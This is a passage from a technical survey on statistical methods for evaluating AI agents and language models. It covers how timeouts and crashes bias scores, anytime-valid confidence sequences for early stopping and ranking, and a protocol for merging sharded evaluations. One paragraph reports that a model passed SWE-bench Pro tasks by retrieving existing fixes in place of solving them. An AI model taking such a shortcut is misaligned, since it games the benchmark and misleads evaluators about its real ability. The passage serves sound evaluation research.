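A timeout is also not always a failure. Terminal-Bench grades whatever state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of the timed-out trials it graded passed. Marking every timeout as wrong would mean estimating yet another quantity.

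### Crashes and missing results

A crashed run has no score, and dropping it is harmless only if the crash is unrelated to the answer. Long runs have more time to crash. In the example, if each minute of running carries a 1% risk of a fault, dropping the crashed runs raises the average from 0.60 to 0.611, because the faults mostly remove ten-minute questions.

Some crashes depend more directly on the agent's behaviour. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 5.8% of Terminal-Bench runs ended in infrastructure errors when the system killed any run that exceeded its recommended memory or processor allowance, compared with 0.5% when there was no limit. Tripling the allowance prevented most of the crashes but barely changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Excluding crashed runs would therefore inflate the score. If it is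 0.60 with crashes counted as failures, excluding the 5.8% of runs that crashed raises it to 0.64.

With more than three times the memory allowance, agents began to succeed with memory-intensive methods, and the score with no limit was 6 points higher than under the strictest setting. Like a time limit, a memory limit is part of what the benchmark measures.

Running the same question again is better than dropping it, because every question stays in the average. It removes the bias entirely if the fault is unrelated to how the attempt was going. But as the *ShorterBetter* comparison suggests, wrong attempts at a question tend to be longer than right ones, so repeating an attempt until one finishes in time favours right answers. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work, excludes attempts that end in a timeout or an execution failure and retries until one runs cleanly.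 Suppose the 60% and 40% in the opening example described quick and slow attempts at the same question. Under a five-minute limit, retrying this way would give an average of 0.80, compared with 0.60 without a limit.

Other benchmarks separate the two kinds of failure. *Async-RBench* (2026) repeats only runs with a documented infrastructure fault and scores those that exhaust their budget. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to speed up programs, also scores runs that time out or run out of memory. For eight of its agents, it collected 768 scored runs and replaced 345 that had ended in interface failures, cancellations or other errors. If a task had more than three eligible runs, it kept the three that finished last. That rule doesn't use the score, but among runs that start together it favours slow ones, which could bias the result slightly downwards.

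An agent may also cause the fault. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer networks and servers, repeats an attempt only if it failed before the agent began work. After that, damage to the environment counts against the agent, and an attempt scores zero if the environment is too broken to grade, so an agent cannot get a second attempt by breaking the environment.

Scoring every missing result as zero can be just as wrong if the grading is at fault. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a leaderboard that graded an episode only if the agent or a simulated user ended it in a particular way, and recorded the rest as failures. Correcting this raised one agent design's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed its 13-point gap to a rival.

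When nobody can tell why results are missing, the evaluator can calculate the score twice, first counting them all as failures and then all as successes. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) planned to report both scores if any episode remained unscorable after a rerun, but none of its 1,080 episodes did. The two scores can be far apart. Buchanan and colleagues set aside about 27% of trials as infrastructure errors in their breakdown of failures. If a benchmark lost that share of its results and the remaining runs scored 0.60, the full score could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.71, before accounting for sampling error.

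## What has been shown so far for evaluations of AI systems?

In 2026, several research groups applied confidence sequences and e-processes to evaluations of language models, so that an evaluator can watch the results and stop early. None of these studies lets each shard of an evaluation stop on its own and then merges the shards' results into one score with guaranteed coverage. A targeted search of preprints found no work that does this either, although a single search can miss things. The studies measure how much early stopping saves, and two of them combine results from models or programs that stop at different times.

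### One model on a fixed question bank

The simplest task is to estimate one model's average score from as few answers as possible. The method in *CELEUS* (2026) starts from a predicted score for every question, for instance from a smaller language model. At each step it picks one unanswered question i with a known probability $q_i$ and computes

$$\hat S=\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{answered}}X_j+\sum_{\text{unanswered}}\hat X_j\Big)+\frac{X_i-\hat X_i}{N\,q_i}.$$

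N is the number of questions in the bank, $X_j$ is a recorded score and $\hat X_j$ is a predicted one. The two sums reflect the scores as they stand before question i, and the last term corrects for errors in the predictions. If the predictions average 0.75 and the model's true average is 0.70, the correction at the first step averages −0.05. Bad predictions therefore make the estimates noisier but do not bias them. The evaluator builds an e-process by betting on these estimates and stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough.

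In tests on real evaluation tasks, the method needed 54–62% fewer answers than competing methods. When the evaluated models were large, predictions from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters cut the number of answers needed by 10–23% compared with the same method without them.

*CELEUS* also gives an interval for the population of questions from which the bank was drawn. It assigns part of the error rate to the sampling of questions from the bank and the rest to the difference between the bank and the population. In the running example, with 0.025 for each, allowing for that difference adds √(log(80)/40,000), or about 0.010, to the half-width, and more answers from the same bank cannot remove it. The guarantee requires the bank to be a random sample from the population and the model to have existed before the sample was drawn, so it does not cover a model tuned on the bank.

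Hsu and Shekhar simulated banks of 500 questions and stopped when the full width of the interval fell to a target between 0.05 and 0.15. They compared two ways of betting. The first uses a likelihood ratio built from the predicted accuracy on each question. Evidence accumulates fastest with this bet if the predictions are right, but wrong predictions directly slow it down. The second bets on a corrected estimate like the one above and is less sensitive to wrong predictions. No rule for choosing questions was best in all five simulated settings, but uniform sampling with the second kind of bet was competitive in every one.

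That finding is convenient for sharded evaluation because eight machines can draw questions uniformly without communicating, whereas an adaptive rule needs the latest results from the whole bank to choose the next question well.

### Rankings of many models

Khosravi and Huo rank many models that answer the same questions in the same random order. For every ordered pair of models, their method bets that the first is better than the second. If a given ranking is correct, some of these bets should not make money. When the average wealth of those bets reaches 20, the method rejects the ranking. It reports only what all the remaining rankings have in common.

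In a replay of question-level results from 395 models, the method certified half of the 190 true pairwise orderings among the twenty highest-scoring models on MMLU by the midpoint of the benchmark, and 99% by the end. It separated the top models more slowly on other benchmarks, certifying 22% of the orderings by the midpoint of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 2% or less by the midpoint of two smaller benchmarks. Across all 395 models, most of which are further apart, it certified 86% by the midpoint of MMLU.

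The same work simulated six equally good models and inspected the results 200 times. Ordinary confidence sets for the ranks, which do not account for repeated looks, were wrong in 30–51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the anytime-valid sets.

The evaluator can also stop testing a model once the question of interest is settled, such as whether the model is in the top three. The wealth of each pair that includes that model then stays at its value after the last question both models answered. The method combines the stopped wealths by averaging, which is valid even though models that share questions are dependent. In a simulation, stopping models one by one required 22% of the full evaluation, compared with 84% when all the models had to stop together. On MMLU, deciding top-three membership for all 395 models required 6.2%. The streams that stop separately belong to different models, so the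 method never has to combine them into one model's score.

*Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) saves more queries by letting models skip questions. Its method, PACE, keeps one e-process for every possible set of K best models. Suppose three models have averaged 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49 so far, and a candidate set contains the first and third. The second model appears to be better than the third, so PACE next bets against this set using the second model's score minus the third's on the same question. Subtracting the scores cancels the question's difficulty. PACE drops a candidate set when its e-process reaches 20 and stops when one set remains. It gives a wrong answer only if it drops the true set, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many candidates there are.

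PACE selects which models answer a question before it has any scores for that question, so skipping models does not bias the bets. In tests with pools of 15 models, PACE found the top five using 35.5–38.4% fewer model answers than Khosravi and Huo's method with retirement. Deciding only whether one chosen model belonged to the top group took 45.6–68.4% fewer answers.

The guarantee covers the correctness of any answer a run gives, but a run may never give one. Kuang and Xia prove that if the models on either side of the cutoff are exactly tied, any valid procedure of this kind runs forever with probability at least 90%. An evaluator therefore needs to set a budget and accept "undecided" as a possible result.

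### Multiplying evidence across blocks

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest to merging shards in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*. They divide a benchmark into blocks whose scores are independent, such as separate dialogues, and run the whole benchmark several times. After each complete run, they multiply the evidence from the blocks.

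The blocks may differ in difficulty, so the size of each bet matters. If $w_m$ is the weight of block m in the benchmark and $w_{\max}$ the largest such weight, the bet on block m is

$$\lambda_m=\lambda\,\frac{w_m}{w_{\max}}.$$

The earlier example of an easy and a hard shard shows why. The shards have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5 and equal weights, so the hypothesis that the average is 0.70 is true. If the sceptic bets equally on both shards that scores exceed 0.70, the expected gain on the easy shard cancels the expected loss on the hard one. Doubling the bet on the easy shard would make the sceptic's expected winnings positive even though the hypothesis is true. Gao and colleagues prove that only bets proportional to the weights prevent this for every combination of block means.

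Multiplying across blocks made the method much faster. In a comparison of ten models on GSM8K, it certified 41 of the 45 pairwise differences after two complete runs, or 26,380 answers. The fastest competing method with the same guarantee needed six runs. On ACEBench, which tests how models use software tools, it identified the top four models after four runs, while a version that treated each complete run as a single block had not identified them after twenty.

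The blocks cannot stop separately, because the gains and losses cancel only if every block is present. Gao and colleagues also warn that different random seeds do not make blocks independent if the blocks share a cache, the state of a provider's servers or randomness in the grader. An evaluator cannot detect such sharing from the scores alone, and must treat the complete run as one block unless sharing can be ruled out.

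### Repeated decisions about self-improving programs

In each round, a self-improving program proposes several edited copies of itself, tests them, and keeps at most one. BranchCert, the method in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gives each round an anytime-valid verdict by comparing every candidate copy with the current program on fixed sets of tasks. It returns one of three results: a named candidate is accepted, no candidate meets the required improvement, or the budget ran out. For a round with error rate α, the probability of wrongly accepting a candidate is at most α/2, and so is the probability of wrongly rejecting them all.

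All rounds draw on one error allowance. If it is 5%, the first round gets 3.0%, the second 0.76% and the eighth 0.05%. The total never exceeds 5%, however many rounds there are.

In six recorded series, Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt over eight rounds. Each full round had 27,000 scores. BranchCert reached a decision after reading 19.4% of them on average, and all 384 replayed decisions matched the full results. A simpler rule, modelled on one that developers use, evaluated candidates on three main tasks and a few control tasks. In 57.8% of replays, it accepted a candidate that did not qualify.

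In BranchCert, candidates stop at different times, and each stopping time can depend on the results of all the other candidates. The intervals remain valid because a confidence sequence keeps its coverage at any random sample size. The method splits the error rate among the candidates and keeps their intervals separate instead of averaging them.

The order of the tasks has to be random. When Wang and colleagues replaced the random order with a fixed one on HELM Lite, a public set of benchmark results, 20.8% of the decisions were wrong. The same problem can arise when a shard processes a question file from top to bottom, since benchmark files often group similar questions.

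*Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of running a service, such as a customer support desk, using cheap scores from a language model and occasional human checks. Its confidence sequences use the human checks to correct the model's scores, and they stay valid when the checks arrive late. An evaluator could use the same approach to correct the scores of a grading model that all the shards share.

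| Study | What it certifies | What ends the run | Form of the data | What can stop separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CELEUS* | One model's average score | Interval reaches the chosen width, or the bank runs out | One stream | Nothing |
| Hsu and Shekhar | One model's average score | Interval reaches the chosen width | One stream | Nothing |
| Khosravi and Huo | Ranks of many models | The evaluator, at any time | One question order for all models | Models |
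| Kuang and Xia | The top K models, or one model's membership | Only one answer remains | One stream, with chosen models answering each question | Models can skip questions and return |
| Gao and colleagues | Which model of each pair is better | The evaluator, after any complete run | Independent blocks | Nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether any candidate is good enough | A verdict, or the budget runs out | One task order for all candidates | Candidates |
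| Ao and colleagues | The best of several configurations | The leader's interval separates from the rest | Configurations sampled in turn | Nothing |

Hait's PromptEval replay combined separate intervals for 57 subjects, but one rule stopped all the subjects together.

### How evaluators run large evaluations in parallel

Running evaluations in parallel is already standard practice. Anthropic defines an evaluation harness as the infrastructure that runs an evaluation from end to end, including running tasks concurrently and recording every step. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spread agent evaluations over hundreds of virtual machines and cut the running time from weeks to hours. They carried out 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, so stopping halfway would have saved about $20,000.

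Early stopping does not always save time. Wang and colleagues repeated one of their rounds on a single graphics processor, sending tasks out in batches before they knew how many they would need. When the batches started at 64 tasks and grew, the run took about as long as scoring everything, probably because small batches leave much of the processor idle. With a full first batch, the run took 1,735 seconds, compared with 2,385 and 3,212 seconds for two runs that scored everything.

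Running in batches also produces answers that go unused. In another repetition of the same round, BranchCert ran 11,136 program–task pairs but had reached its decision after reading 9,595 of them. The unread answers do not affect the guarantee, because the method reads scores in the random order it drew at the start.

### Settings that make shards unequal

Merging assumes that a question has the same chance of a right answer on every shard. Measurements on coding agents show that this assumption can easily fail. Anthropic noticed that its own Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard, and then found that memory and processor limits could change scores by 6 points. The leaderboard's system let memory and processor use briefly exceed the recommended amount.

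The effect is smaller on tasks that need less memory. Anthropic ran ten attempts at each of 227 problems from SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing real software, and varied the available memory. Scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the standard memory. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the system kills a run. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations match. Three points is nearly the half-width of the merged interval in the running example.

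Network access can affect scores more than hardware does. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reports that in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro, one model retrieved an existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes, that model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. If half the shards had open access and half did not, the first model's merged score would be about 80%, which does not match its score in either setting.

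Scores still vary between runs when the settings are identical. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 problems. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. This is ordinary sampling error, which a confidence interval already allows for if the runs are independent.

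Differences in settings between shards cause a systematic error that is hard to detect from the shard scores. Suppose one of the eight shards in the running example runs under a strict memory limit that lowers its accuracy by 6 points. With 250 answers, its accuracy is only about two standard errors below the combined accuracy of the other seven, and the best and worst of eight identical shards typically differ by about 8 points by chance alone. The faulty shard lowers the merged score by 0.75 points. Four such shards would lower it by 3 points, nearly as much as the margin of ±3.4 points. The scores are not precise enough to identify the faulty shards, so the evaluator has to compare the recorded settings.

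Infrastructure trouble can also reduce the number of questions a model is tested on. According to Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmarks, this is why OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. A model that scored 0.70 on those 477 could score anywhere from 0.668 to 0.714 on all 500.

### When the model changes during a run

A provider may update a model while an evaluation is running, or send requests to servers with different software. The anytime-valid studies assume that neither happens. Gao and colleagues, for example, require every complete run to have the same distribution of scores.

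Suppose the first 1,000 answers come from a version with accuracy 0.70 and the next 1,000 from a version with accuracy 0.74. The merged score is about 0.72, which is neither version's accuracy. The proof behind the normal-mixture interval limits the distance between the observed average and the average of the true means behind the individual answers, even if those means change along the way. The interval therefore contains 0.72 with probability at least 95%. Similarly, if shards use different hardware, the interval covers the average over the settings that produced the answers.

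Methods that adjust their bets during the run do not generally have this property, because they can bet more while the accuracy is high and less while it is low. Proportional bets solve this problem for blocks.

If each answer carries a version label, the evaluator can start a new confidence sequence when the version changes. The 1,000 answers from the new version give a half-width of 0.052. If the evaluator publishes an interval for each version and wants both to be correct together with 95% probability, each needs an error rate of 0.025, which gives ±0.056. The label has to determine the split, because an evaluator who searches the scores for the most striking break is testing many possible splits, and the intervals do not account for that.

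Without version labels, the evaluator can check for a model update by asking the same control questions at the start and end of the evaluation. Some scores will change even if the model does not. When Wang and colleagues reran the same prompts at temperature 0, between 5.7% and 6.6% of the scores differed from those recorded. At that rate, about 12 of 200 control questions would change score, and the change in accuracy would have a standard error of 1.7 points. The check can therefore catch an update that shifts accuracy by a large amount, but it would usually miss a 2-point shift.

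Providers' servers can also affect results even when the version doesn't change. Anthropic observed informally that pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. Running all the shards over the same hours at least exposes them to the same conditions, and spreading the evaluation over several days averages out some of the variation.

### A protocol for the running example

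The results so far are enough to design an evaluation in which the eight shards can stop separately. Before sending the first question, the evaluator sets and records the following.

1. The target mean is the average accuracy of one named model version over the bank of 20,000 questions, each with equal weight. The error rate is 0.05, and the normal mixture uses ρ = 500.
2. All shards use the same prompt, decoding settings, harness, grading model, network access, memory allocation and time limit. The limit applies to each question separately, and a late answer counts as wrong.
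3. A recorded random seed produces eight lists of questions. Every entry is a fresh random draw from the whole bank, so a question can appear twice. In 2,000 draws, about 97 will be repeats.
4. A repeated question gets a new run, not a stored answer, and the shards share no cache of answers.
5. A shard reruns a question only after a documented fault that has nothing to do with the model's behaviour, such as a disk failure.

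For each question, the shard logs the question's identifier and position on the list, the start and finish times, the score, the model version and the machine's settings. It also keeps the full transcript and a record of every fault and rerun. The coordinator can use the start times to put the answers from all the shards into dispatch order, and the version labels to check whether the model changed.

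Each shard works through its list of questions in order. It may stop for any reason, including its own results, the results of other shards or an exhausted budget. After that, it starts no new questions, but it finishes and counts every question it has already started. This avoids the bias from counting answers in the order they finish. The coordinator may look at partial results at any time to decide whether to stop the run. An interval published while questions are still running has to use only the answers that come before the first unfinished question in dispatch order.

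To merge the shards, the coordinator adds up their answers and their right answers and applies the one-machine formula to the totals. Suppose five shards complete 250 answers each, and the other three stop at 212, 180 and 158. The total is 1,800 answers. If 1,260 of them are right, the merged accuracy is 0.70, and the half-width is

$$\frac{1}{3{,}600}\sqrt{2{,}300\,\log\frac{2{,}300}{500\times 0.0025}}\approx 0.037.$$

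An evaluator may not drop a shard because its score looks odd. If the logs show that a shard ran with the wrong settings, the evaluator should rerun that shard's whole list with the correct settings and disclose the rerun. The decision to rerun must be based on the settings, and preferably made by someone who has not seen the scores.

The evaluator may then publish the claim that, under the stated settings, this model version's average accuracy on the bank of 20,000 questions is between 0.663 and 0.737, with 95% anytime-valid confidence. This claim implies that accuracy exceeds 0.65. If the interval is too wide, the shards can resume where they left off, and the same formula applies to the larger totals.

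A claim about the wider population of questions also requires the question bank to be a random sample of that population, and the margin widens to about ±0.050 if the evaluator splits the error rate equally. A claim about correct answers, rather than answers the grading model accepted, requires people to check the grading.

The evaluator can use the narrower ordinary interval, 0.70 ± 0.020, only after committing to collect 250 answers per shard and check the results once, at the end. If each shard has to keep its own subject and stop separately, the coordinator needs to use the union-of-intersections test instead of the pooled totals.
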